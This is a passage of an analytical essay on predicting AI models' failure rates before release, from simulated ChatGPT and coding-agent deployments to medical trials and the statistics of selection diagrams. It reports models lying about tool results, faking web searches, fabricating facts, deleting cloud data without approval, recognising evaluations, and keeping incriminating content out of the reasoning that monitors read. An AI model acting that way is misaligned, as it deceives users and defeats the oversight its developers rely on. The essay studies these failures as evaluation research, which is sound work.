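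The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Four releases allow three forecasts, each from one model to the next. The judge tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are kinds of deception, such as inventing a tool's output.

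The sample contains only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file. The same exclusions apply to the forecasts and the outcomes, so they don't make the comparison unfair. But the comparison only tests whether a rate carries over from one model's ChatGPT users to the next model's. It doesn't cover, for example, an accounting firm whose staff upload client files through a business account.

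The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison.

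### Did simulation beat simpler forecasts?

The study compares the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumes the new model will fail at the same rate as the old one.

The simulation and the challenging prompts can each be used to predict whether failures in nine categories of disallowed content will become more or less common. Over three releases, this gives 27 predictions per method.

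| Change in the actual rate | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The simulation was better at predicting large changes, which matter most for deciding whether to release a model. It was right in five cases where the challenging prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good, a split this lopsided would occur about 6% of the time. Three of the five cases concern extremism, where none of the models failed on the challenging prompts. Those prompts therefore could not predict the direction of change, and the study counts these ties as wrong.

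The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. Some failures are always far more common than others, so any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing changes. The median error is also about the same for both, a factor of 1.5.

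The table shows five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which no one could have learned from the old rate. But it greatly underestimated calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about 3.

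The researchers preregistered a test of the simulation against the no-change assumption. The test scores each forecast by how unlikely the observed number of failures was under that forecast, which gives common failures the most weight. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Its good forecast for lying about tools and its bad one for fabricated facts nearly cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. Against the baseline from challenging prompts, the simulation scored better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this result is not confirmatory because they corrected that baseline after seeing the outcomes.

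In the study, the simulation came closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose failure rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Splitting the categories this way favors the simulation, because a no-change forecast has to be off by at least 1.5-fold in the first group, and nobody knows before release which categories will be in it. I think the study supports using simulation to warn of large changes, but it does not show that simulation estimates failure rates better than the previous model's record does.

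### Where did the errors come from?

Let w be a conversation up to the user's latest message, and m the new model. The two rates are

- forecast: Σ_w P(Y=1 | do(m), w) P(w)
- actual: Σ_w P*(Y=1 | do(m), w) P*(w | do(m))

A simulation and ChatGPT's actual deployment can differ in the mix of conversations or in how often the model fails in a given conversation. The failure rate in a given conversation can differ even with identical weights if the simulation's software differs from ChatGPT's, for example because a simulated browser returns different pages.

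To separate the two sources, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to its own users' conversations. The total error then splits into two ratios:

actual / forecast = (actual / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / replay of old conversations).

The first ratio measures how unfaithful the simulation is, because the model and the conversations are the same on both sides. The second measures the effect of the changed conversations. The largest errors came mostly from the unfaithful simulation. The study estimates that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfectly faithful simulation. For calculator hacking, this leaves a factor of at least 8 that the changed conversations can't explain.

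The most harmful selection node in the diagram was therefore at the deployment context, and it represented a difference the evaluators had introduced themselves. They suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. A developer can check for this problem before a release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the resulting failure rates with its known ones.

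Old conversations were a better substitute for new ones than we might have expected, given that users react to what a model writes. In preliminary experiments, simulating several rounds of conversation didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. But the models were successive versions of one product, and the researchers warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

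Failure rates also typically varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. GPT-5.4's actual rates cover only two weeks in March 2026, so a perfect forecast for those weeks could still be wrong for May. The researchers concluded that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

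### Failures that nobody had listed

Forecasting requires a list of failures to count, so the study also used an automated audit to search the simulated replies for new kinds of misbehavior. Run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, the audit would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, so the researchers infer that no new kind of misaligned behavior occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies. This inference assumes that the audit never misses a behavior that appears at least ten times in the sample, but the only evidence of the audit's sensitivity comes from one fairly common behavior.

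OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that simulating deployment can't measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Did the models recognize the simulation?

Cues that reveal a test are part of the input, so real conversations should contain few of them. The researchers checked this with GPT-5.2, using three measures.

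| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls the conversation a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning discusses grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The conventional tests include programming and mathematics benchmarks as well as tests for deception and cheating. The model usually recognized them by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out what the model could do or asking for help with schoolwork.

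This is strong evidence that replayed chats look like real ones, and it shows a clear advantage over conventional tests. But the evidence comes from the most favorable case, because GPT-5.2 was replying to its own users.

### Coding agents

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one session, and letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the very harm that the evaluator wants to forecast. The researchers instead had a second language model invent the result of each command. To make the results realistic, they gave this simulator

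- the original session,
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands,
- a database of past commands and their results, and
- read-only access to network services.

The test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. When GPT-5.4 was the simulated agent, its rates of misaligned behavior were close to those in real sessions.

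The original session is less useful when the new agent runs different commands from the old one, because the simulator then has to invent the results. Later simulations were easier to detect. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol picked the simulated ending 42.6% of the time.

That card also contains a forecast for OpenAI's internal use. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 coding tasks, and a monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without approval, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Allowing for chance, this implies that Astra would receive about 30% to 70% fewer such flags than Sol.

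One reason to be cautious about this forecast is that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed such awareness, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

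The monitor also relies on reading the model's reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehavior but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would be misbehaving equally often, and the difference in flag counts would come entirely from the judge's labels. The flag counts alone can't rule this out, but I doubt it is the full explanation, because OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better behaved than Sol.

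### What can outsiders do without ChatGPT's logs?

The study repeated its forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Researchers gathered them by offering people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

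These are good results for conversations two or three years out of date, but the averages hide how much accuracy varied between kinds of failure. In a companion analysis of five OpenAI models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) singled out six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished the work. Forecast errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. Across all categories, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.65.

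We would expect this from a lack of overlap. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll did not try it, but an outsider could weight WildChat's topics to match the monthly topic shares that OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT. This might improve the forecasts for ordinary chat. It can't help with long sessions that use tools, because WildChat has almost none to reweight.

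Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. In the main study, hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that chance could explain. Sheahan and Carroll found a similar small increase overall, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which a judge can't recognize without knowing that the model was uncertain.

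Sheahan and Carroll also tried the method on 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for provoking serious misbehavior, and the two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. But the other companies' actual failure rates are private, so agreement between the tests can't show that either one predicts those rates. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may also favor OpenAI's models.

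Outsiders can therefore use public data to estimate the rate of an ordinary chatbot failure, probably to within a factor of three. For coding agents, the study provides no validated public substitute.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now publishes simulation forecasts when it releases models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced them as a pilot. The harassment forecasts in that card and the next two show how hard it is to compare such forecasts, even within one company.

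| Card | Model | Forecast harassment per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 46.6 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 56 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.6 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) compared simulations of the last two models and found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the apparent drop in harassment of more than 80% between them must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI simulated and measured the failures. According to the card, these changes also made it infeasible to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. A forecast can be tested only if the forecaster keeps the old measuring procedure and runs it again after the release, as the GPT-5.4 study did.

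The simulation seems to have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. Two months later, replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave rates that differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but several of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large for chance to explain.

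The GPT-5.6 card emphasizes relative changes, such as a 40% increase in disallowed sexual content, because any bias that affects both simulations equally will cancel. Each of its statistical tests had up to a 10% chance of a false positive, and OpenAI did not correct for running many of them, so some of the reported changes may be noise. Bias is also not guaranteed to cancel. If the researchers had forecast GPT-5.4's rates by multiplying GPT-5.2's actual rates by the simulated change, their forecasts would have been closer to the truth in four of the nine categories of disallowed content, further away in four, and the same in one.

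One later forecast has been partly checked. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 in employees' coding sessions. OpenAI reports that monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size, but the card includes no registered forecast to compare them with.

Outside critics have mostly debated what the forecasts mean. OpenAI described GPT-5.5 as slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in coding sessions, almost entirely in minor ways. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi suggested that the model's greater willingness to act might explain the increase, but still considered it backsliding. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison with actual rates because only OpenAI has the conversations.

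## What if failure depends on the user as well as the answer?

The forecasts tested on ChatGPT covered failures that a judge could recognize by reading the conversation. But advice can also fail in ways that the conversation doesn't show. A diet plan that suits most people may harm someone recovering from anorexia, and a correct diagnosis does no good if the patient ignores it. To estimate how often such failures happen, an evaluator needs data about users as well as their conversations.

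### An arrow from the user to failure

In the diagram for a single reply, the user's traits E affect failure only by changing the full input W. Now add a direct arrow, E → Y. The model still gives the same distribution of replies to the same input everywhere, but the failure rate for an input can differ between populations, because the path

S → E → Y

stays open when W is fixed.

Suppose a typical reply to "How can I lose weight without a gym?" is a failure only if the person asking has had an eating disorder. If 2% of the people who ask a fitness company's chatbot have had one, compared with 20% of those who ask a student counseling service's chatbot, the same reply fails ten times as often at the counseling service. Running the model on a sample of the target's messages worked before, but it doesn't help here because the messages look identical.

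The evaluator has to adjust for the user and the input together:

P*(Y=1 | do(m)) = Σ_{w,e} P(Y=1 | do(m), w, e) P*(w, e).

This resembles reweighting by user type, but e must now include whatever circumstances make a reply harmful, and often nobody has recorded them.

The problem can arise even if both products have the same users. Suppose that in each of two apps, 10% of the people who ask about weight loss have had an eating disorder. One app asks about medical history, and 80% of those who have had an eating disorder mention it. The other app doesn't ask, and nobody mentions it. Among messages that don't mention an eating disorder, about 2% in the first app come from someone who has had one, compared with 10% in the second. W is a collider between the user's traits and the selection node at W, so conditioning on W links the two. That link didn't matter while traits affected failure only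 through W, but the new arrow means they also affect it directly.

### How much do the user's circumstances matter?

In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues scored the same replies with and without knowledge of the user. They used Reddit posts to produce six questions on each of eight themes, such as debt and weight management. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, and the researchers kept three clients per level for each theme. A highly vulnerable client faces several risks at once, such as debt, illness and isolation.

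Three models answered the questions without any information about the client. OpenAI's o3 then rated each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for each client. The table gives the average ratings.

| Model and topic | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, health | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
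| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5, finance | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |

One of the invented clients is a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. When asked how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan, a model recommended eating a bit less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist. It advised people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end of its answer. Kempermann and colleagues explain that tracking weight and waist size like this can trigger a relapse.

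The replies are the same across each row of the table, so the differences come from the direct arrow or from the judge. Nobody checked o3's ratings against experts' ratings, and a judge given a description of a fragile client might rate almost any reply lower. The direction of the effect is believable, but the drop of about two points doesn't measure harm.

The rating for a generic user is also not an average over real users. If 60% of a health service's users had low vulnerability, 30% medium and 10% high, GPT-5's average would be 4.88, below its rating of 5.08 for a generic user.

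Users can reduce the problem by describing their circumstances. If a message contained everything about the user that matters, the full input would be s-admissible again. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the client to each question. They asked professionals which facts matter most for safe advice, and asked regular users of language models which facts they would likely mention. The two groups' top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

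For highly vulnerable clients, adding five facts reduced the average gap between the two ratings from 2.22 to 1.44 points for Claude's health advice and from 1.88 to 0.71 for Gemini's financial advice. These are averages of absolute differences, so random variation in the ratings would keep them above zero even if the two ratings agreed on average. Users said what they would disclose, but they may disclose less in practice.

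### A medical trial with real users

A correct reply can also fail to help, depending on what the user does with it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten written medical cases, imagined being the patient, and said which conditions might explain the symptoms and what level of care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

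Three of the groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

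If failure means not naming any relevant condition, the failure rate rose from about 5% to more than 65%. The control group was better than the people using models at naming conditions and about as good at choosing care.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's first message left out necessary details in 16 of them. Seven of those 16 users added symptoms later, but some of the information never reached the models. This is another case of the direct arrow from user to failure, because the right answer depends on the patient's illness, which the message may not reveal.

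The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but users often left it out of their final answers. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

The participants weren't ill or frightened, and the models date from 2024. Better models might help, but Bean and colleagues note that higher scores on medical benchmarks may not lead to better results for users. Results also depend on who the users are. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without one. The cases differed from Bean's, so medical training may explain only part of the difference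 between the two studies' results.

### Splitting the gap into parts

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to divide the fall from 95% to 34% into three steps. To place them in the diagram, let D be the user's final decision, which here is the list of conditions they name. It depends on the conversation and on the user, and it determines whether there is a failure:

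R → D → Y, with E → D and E → Y.

| What changes | Accuracy | Selection node at | Data needed from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients write the query instead of doctors | 95% to 83% | First input, W₁ | Users' first messages |
| A conversation replaces a single message | 83% to 64% | Later inputs, W₂ onward | Recorded conversations |
| The user gives the final answer | 64% to 34% | Decision, D | A trial with real users |

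The size of each step depends on the order. Raman and colleagues introduced patient-written queries first, which lowered the score by 12 points, and then conversations, which lowered it by another 19. Suppose the models would have scored 90% in conversations with patients who described their cases as fully as the doctors did. If conversations had come first, they would have lowered the score by 5 points, and patient-written queries would have lowered it by another 26. The total is 31 points in either order, because the score starts at 95% and ends at 64%.

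That total would change if the user's decision came first. Accuracy after the decision was 34/64, or about 53%, of what it was before. If people lost the same proportion of correct answers when they read replies to complete descriptions, accuracy would fall from 95% to about 50%. The decision would then account for 45 points and everything else for 16. Raman and colleagues' 30 points still correctly measure how far a benchmark with realistic conversations would overestimate accuracy with these users. But fixing the conversations wouldn't necessarily give users the other 31 points. In this example, they would gain only 16.

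The last step is also a remainder, because Raman and colleagues subtracted the trial's 34% from 64% rather than measuring the effect of decisions separately. The 30 points therefore include any other difference between the two measurements. For example, an answer counted as correct if any condition on the list was relevant. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation and users named 1.33, so users had fewer chances to be right. The 64% figure is also uncertain, since Bean and colleagues' own counts of conversations that mentioned a relevant condition average about 69%, which would make the remainder about 35 points.

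### What would permit transport?

Let h be a whole conversation and let e include the user's actual illness. The failure rate in the target is

P*(Y=1 | do(m)) = Σ_{e,h,d} P(Y=1 | e, d) P*(d | e, h) P*(e, h | do(m)).

The first factor is the doctors' rule for marking answers, which can stay the same everywhere. The second describes users' decisions, and the third describes their conversations with the new model.

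For the conversations, the evaluator can start with first messages from the target and run the model on them. But a log of messages doesn't show what illness each person had, so the evaluator also needs later diagnoses, or has to give volunteers known cases, as Bean and colleagues did. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's account and a clean test question the preformulation gap. Doctors close it by asking questions. The paper cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final one for 66 of 80 patients.

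Test questions can also make a model look worse than it is. An earlier study reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The study's tests forced the model to choose a letter from A to D and didn't let it ask questions. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) tested five newer models with exam-style and patient-style messages and attributed those failures to this format. An evaluator therefore can't assume that realistic messages always raise the failure rate.

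As in the two-round tax chats, later messages depend on the model, so the recorded conversations should ideally come from the new one.

Decisions are the hardest part to observe. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues argue in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), a summary for general readers, that no benchmark can show whether patients follow a model's advice. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), just under half of the 63 people who had used chatbots for health information said they followed the advice. That figure doesn't separate good advice from bad, but the formula depends on how people respond to each.

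A trial of one model can help predict results for another if users' decisions carry over. Suppose people name a relevant condition after 50% of the conversations in which the model mentions one and after 5% of the others. If the model mentions one in 64% of conversations, the share of people who get it right is

0.64 × 50% + 0.36 × 5% ≈ 34%,

as in the trial. A new model that mentions a relevant condition in 90% of conversations would raise this to 45.5%, so more than half of the users would still fail.

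This prediction assumes that people respond to a mention the same way whichever model makes it. That is doubtful if the new model sounds more or less confident than the old one. In an earlier experiment called Rel-A.I., people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. For college mathematics, they relied on 90.1% of answers that began with strong expressions of certainty and 14.6% of those that began with weak ones. A summary such as "mentioned the condition" is therefore too coarse unless both models express similar confidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of model, users and task.

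### BenchmarkCards

Raman and colleagues propose BenchmarkCards to make these differences visible. On each card, a benchmark's designers state who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the necessary information, whether the model gets one message or a conversation, whether its output counts as the final decision, and what outcome they measured. Anyone planning to deploy a model then notes which of these conditions hold in their own setting.

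Each condition that doesn't hold suggests a place for a selection node, so a completed card is a good start on a selection diagram. But the card doesn't show which variables to adjust for, and Raman and colleagues haven't tested whether the cards improve decisions.

They divide the conditions into task assumptions, which conversation data can test, and outcome assumptions, which also require data on what happens to users. Their test of a task assumption checks whether prompts and replies have the same distribution in the benchmark and in deployment. This is stricter than transport requires. The assumption would fail the test if real users punctuated their prompts worse, even if punctuation had no effect on failures. It would also fail if the mix of questions differed, even if reweighting could correct for the difference.

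A trial can also measure the wrong outcome. Raman and colleagues describe a study in which health workers thought more highly of notes they had written with a language model's help, but were no better at deciding which patients needed tests. Patients' health is even further removed from the conditions that Bean's participants named.

### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Trials with real users are slow, so many evaluators use a language model to simulate the user. Simulated users are a separate source population. The diagram may need selection nodes at the first message, the later messages and the decision, wherever simulated users might behave differently from real ones.

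Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Across the ten cases, the simulated scores for naming conditions had no relationship to the human scores for any of the three models, so they gave little indication of which cases people would find hard.

Simulated customers make an AI agent look better too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The agent failed on 36.4% of tasks with people but on as few as 22.2% with simulated customers. It failed more often with four models trained specifically to imitate users than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following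 their role instructions.

Simulated users are easy to help, which partly explains the lower failure rates. When GPT-4o played a customer, it was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and it almost never wrote a short message. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found a similar pattern when seven simulators attempted the tasks from 1,000 real conversations. People wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that worked from prompts averaged between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also generally revealed more about themselves. A test with such users will miss many of the failures caused by real people leaving something out.

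The evidence on decisions is worse, although it comes from older open models. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) asked language models to make the choices from the Rel-A.I. experiment. One small model never relied on the answer, and another relied on it at least 66% of the time, however uncertain the wording. The most accurate model was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It also predicted differences in reliance between subjects less accurately than a rule that assumes there are none.

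Better instructions may not solve this. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's prompt to correct the differences they had found, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. *SIM-UT* (2026), which tests medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, bases its simulated patients on real conversations. It reports that this reduces the number of failures reaching users, but says monitoring after release is still necessary.

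Simulated users are still useful for finding failures and making rough comparisons between agents. To estimate a failure rate, Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a subset of the tasks. An evaluator can then add the average gap between people and simulated users to the simulated rate, as with the earlier persona ratings.

The correction also has to hold for the target's users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks on which an agent had succeeded half the time on average with simulated users. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with Americans who speak Standard American English, so the average correction for them would be close to zero. It succeeded only 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, for whom the correction would be about 11 points.

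Even for the first group, the close match is an average over errors that cancel. With American participants overall, the agent succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but on only 39.0% of those with a simulated success rate of 60%. Some of this is chance, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks by the results of only five simulated runs, and an agent that fails a task five times may succeed on the sixth. But if the pattern is real, a correction measured on one mix of easy and hard tasks will be wrong for another. The evaluator would have to measure the correction separately by difficulty and user group, then weight the results to match the target.

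## Are selection diagrams worth their assumptions?

Even a correction measured separately for each user group assumes that people in the same group behave the same way in the test as in the target. A selection diagram represents this kind of assumption by leaving out a selection node. The main objections to the method are that nobody can check these assumptions and that evaluators may not need them.

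### Nobody can see a missing node

An evaluator who has tested the tax model only in a laboratory has no data from the accounting firm, so they can't tell from the test results whether the firm's routine questions resemble those in the test. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that their method is of immediate use only to an analyst who already knows, at least roughly, where two populations may differ. They also concede that this knowledge may be incomplete and that the graph itself may be uncertain. They argue that the analysis still shows which knowledge is missing and how much the conclusion depends on it.

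The tax example supports this defense. An evaluator unsure whether the full input needs a selection node knows to find out whether the firm's clients ask different things within each category.

If someone has recorded outcomes in the target, data can help choose the adjustment variables. Lelova and colleagues built their comparison of source experiments and target records into a program that searches for these variables without a graph. A suitable set must be s-admissible and remove confounding in the target. With 20 recorded variables there are more than a million possible sets, too many to try. But Lelova and colleagues prove that if any suitable set exists, one lies within the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest group of variables that, once known, makes all the others useless for predicting the outcome. The program starts with no variables and adds or removes one at a time, as long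 as each change helps the target's records predict the experiment's results. If the final set is more likely unsuitable than suitable, the program gives no estimate.

In one simulation, adjusting for both recorded variables would have biased the estimate. The program dropped the harmful one and made better predictions than methods that used both. For a harder test, Lelova and colleagues took a marketing experiment with about 64,000 customers and altered the outcomes so that no set of variables was suitable. When the most affected group made up 29% of customers, the program rejected the full set of variables in all 20 runs, even with 50 experimental records. When the group made up 15%, the program rejected the full set in 5 of 20 runs with 50 records and in 10 of 20 with 1,000. A rival test designed for small groups, when set to a strict tolerance, rejected the full set every time with 300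 or more records.

Missing a small group is a serious weakness when estimating failure rates. In the earlier example with two tasks and two types of user, specialist requests from novices made up 2% of the test but accounted for most of the failures in the target. Before release, an evaluator would also have to run the search on an older model's records, and the new model may be sensitive to different features of the input. Even a successful search doesn't produce a selection diagram, because, as Lelova and colleagues point out, data alone cannot identify one.

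### How much does reweighting explain?

Social scientists have repeated the same experiments at many sites, so researchers can predict one site's result from another's and see how often the prediction holds. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) did this in *Beyond Reweighting* with two large projects that together contain 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they used the full results from the first but only the participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education and political ideology, from the second. They then calculated a 95% prediction interval for the second site's result.

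Intervals that ignored the differences between sites contained the second site's result less than 95% of the time. Reweighting by participants' characteristics didn't fix this, and sometimes it made the intervals less reliable because they didn't allow for the differences that remained. It also didn't reliably move the estimates closer to the second site's result. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of welfare-to-work experiments, in which participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. In another set of studies they cite, adjusted estimates were right on average, but large errors at individual sites can cancel in an average.

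These results are evidence against reweighting by whatever characteristics happen to be on record. They are weaker evidence against selection diagrams, because nobody used a diagram to choose the characteristics. They show that age, education and the other characteristics used were not s-admissible, but leave open whether another set would have been. The experiments also measured people's judgments, and different people can respond differently to the same input. A language model responds to the same full input in the same way everywhere, so the results matter most where an evaluator uses coarse categories or where failure depends on what users do.

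Jin and colleagues found another use for the recorded characteristics. They measured how far apart two sites were by

t = √(average of (difference in means / standard deviation)²),

where the average is over the characteristics. The error that remained after adjustment, also measured in standard deviations, was usually smaller than t. This suggests the interval

adjusted estimate ± t × s,

where s is the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the characteristics don't explain. For most hypotheses, these intervals contained the second site's result at least 95% of the time, and they were much narrower than worst-case intervals.

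The proposed explanation is that sites differ because of many small, random influences, so unrecorded factors shift about as much as recorded ones. Jin and colleagues warn that this may not hold when recruitment changes, for instance from university students to middle-aged people. A benchmark that a designer filled with hard prompts is a similar case. The intervals would also be wide for rare failures. If a model fails on 2% of requests, the standard deviation of a single outcome is about 14 percentage points. Even a small distance of t = 0.1 then gives a range of 0.6% to 3.4%.

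### Can a diagram express a constant ratio?

Suppose the firm's older tax model fails on 4% of its clients' questions, and a new model fails half as often as the older one in the developer's test. If the firm's mix of questions is unknown, an ordinary selection diagram provides no formula for the new model's failure rate at the firm. The natural prediction of 2% assumes that the new model would also fail half as often as the older one on the firm's questions.

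Huitfeldt and colleagues object that such methods ignore the relation between what happens with a treatment and what happens without it. They imagine a trial in which homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. If unmeasured causes of heart disease differ in another population, an analyst who requires the outcomes themselves to be comparable can't predict anything there, although most people would expect homeopathy to have no effect there either. *A directed acyclic graph for interactions* (Nilsson, Bonander and colleagues, 2021) similarly notes that standard causal graphs can't show whether causes interact on a chosen scale, and proposes a new type of graph that can.

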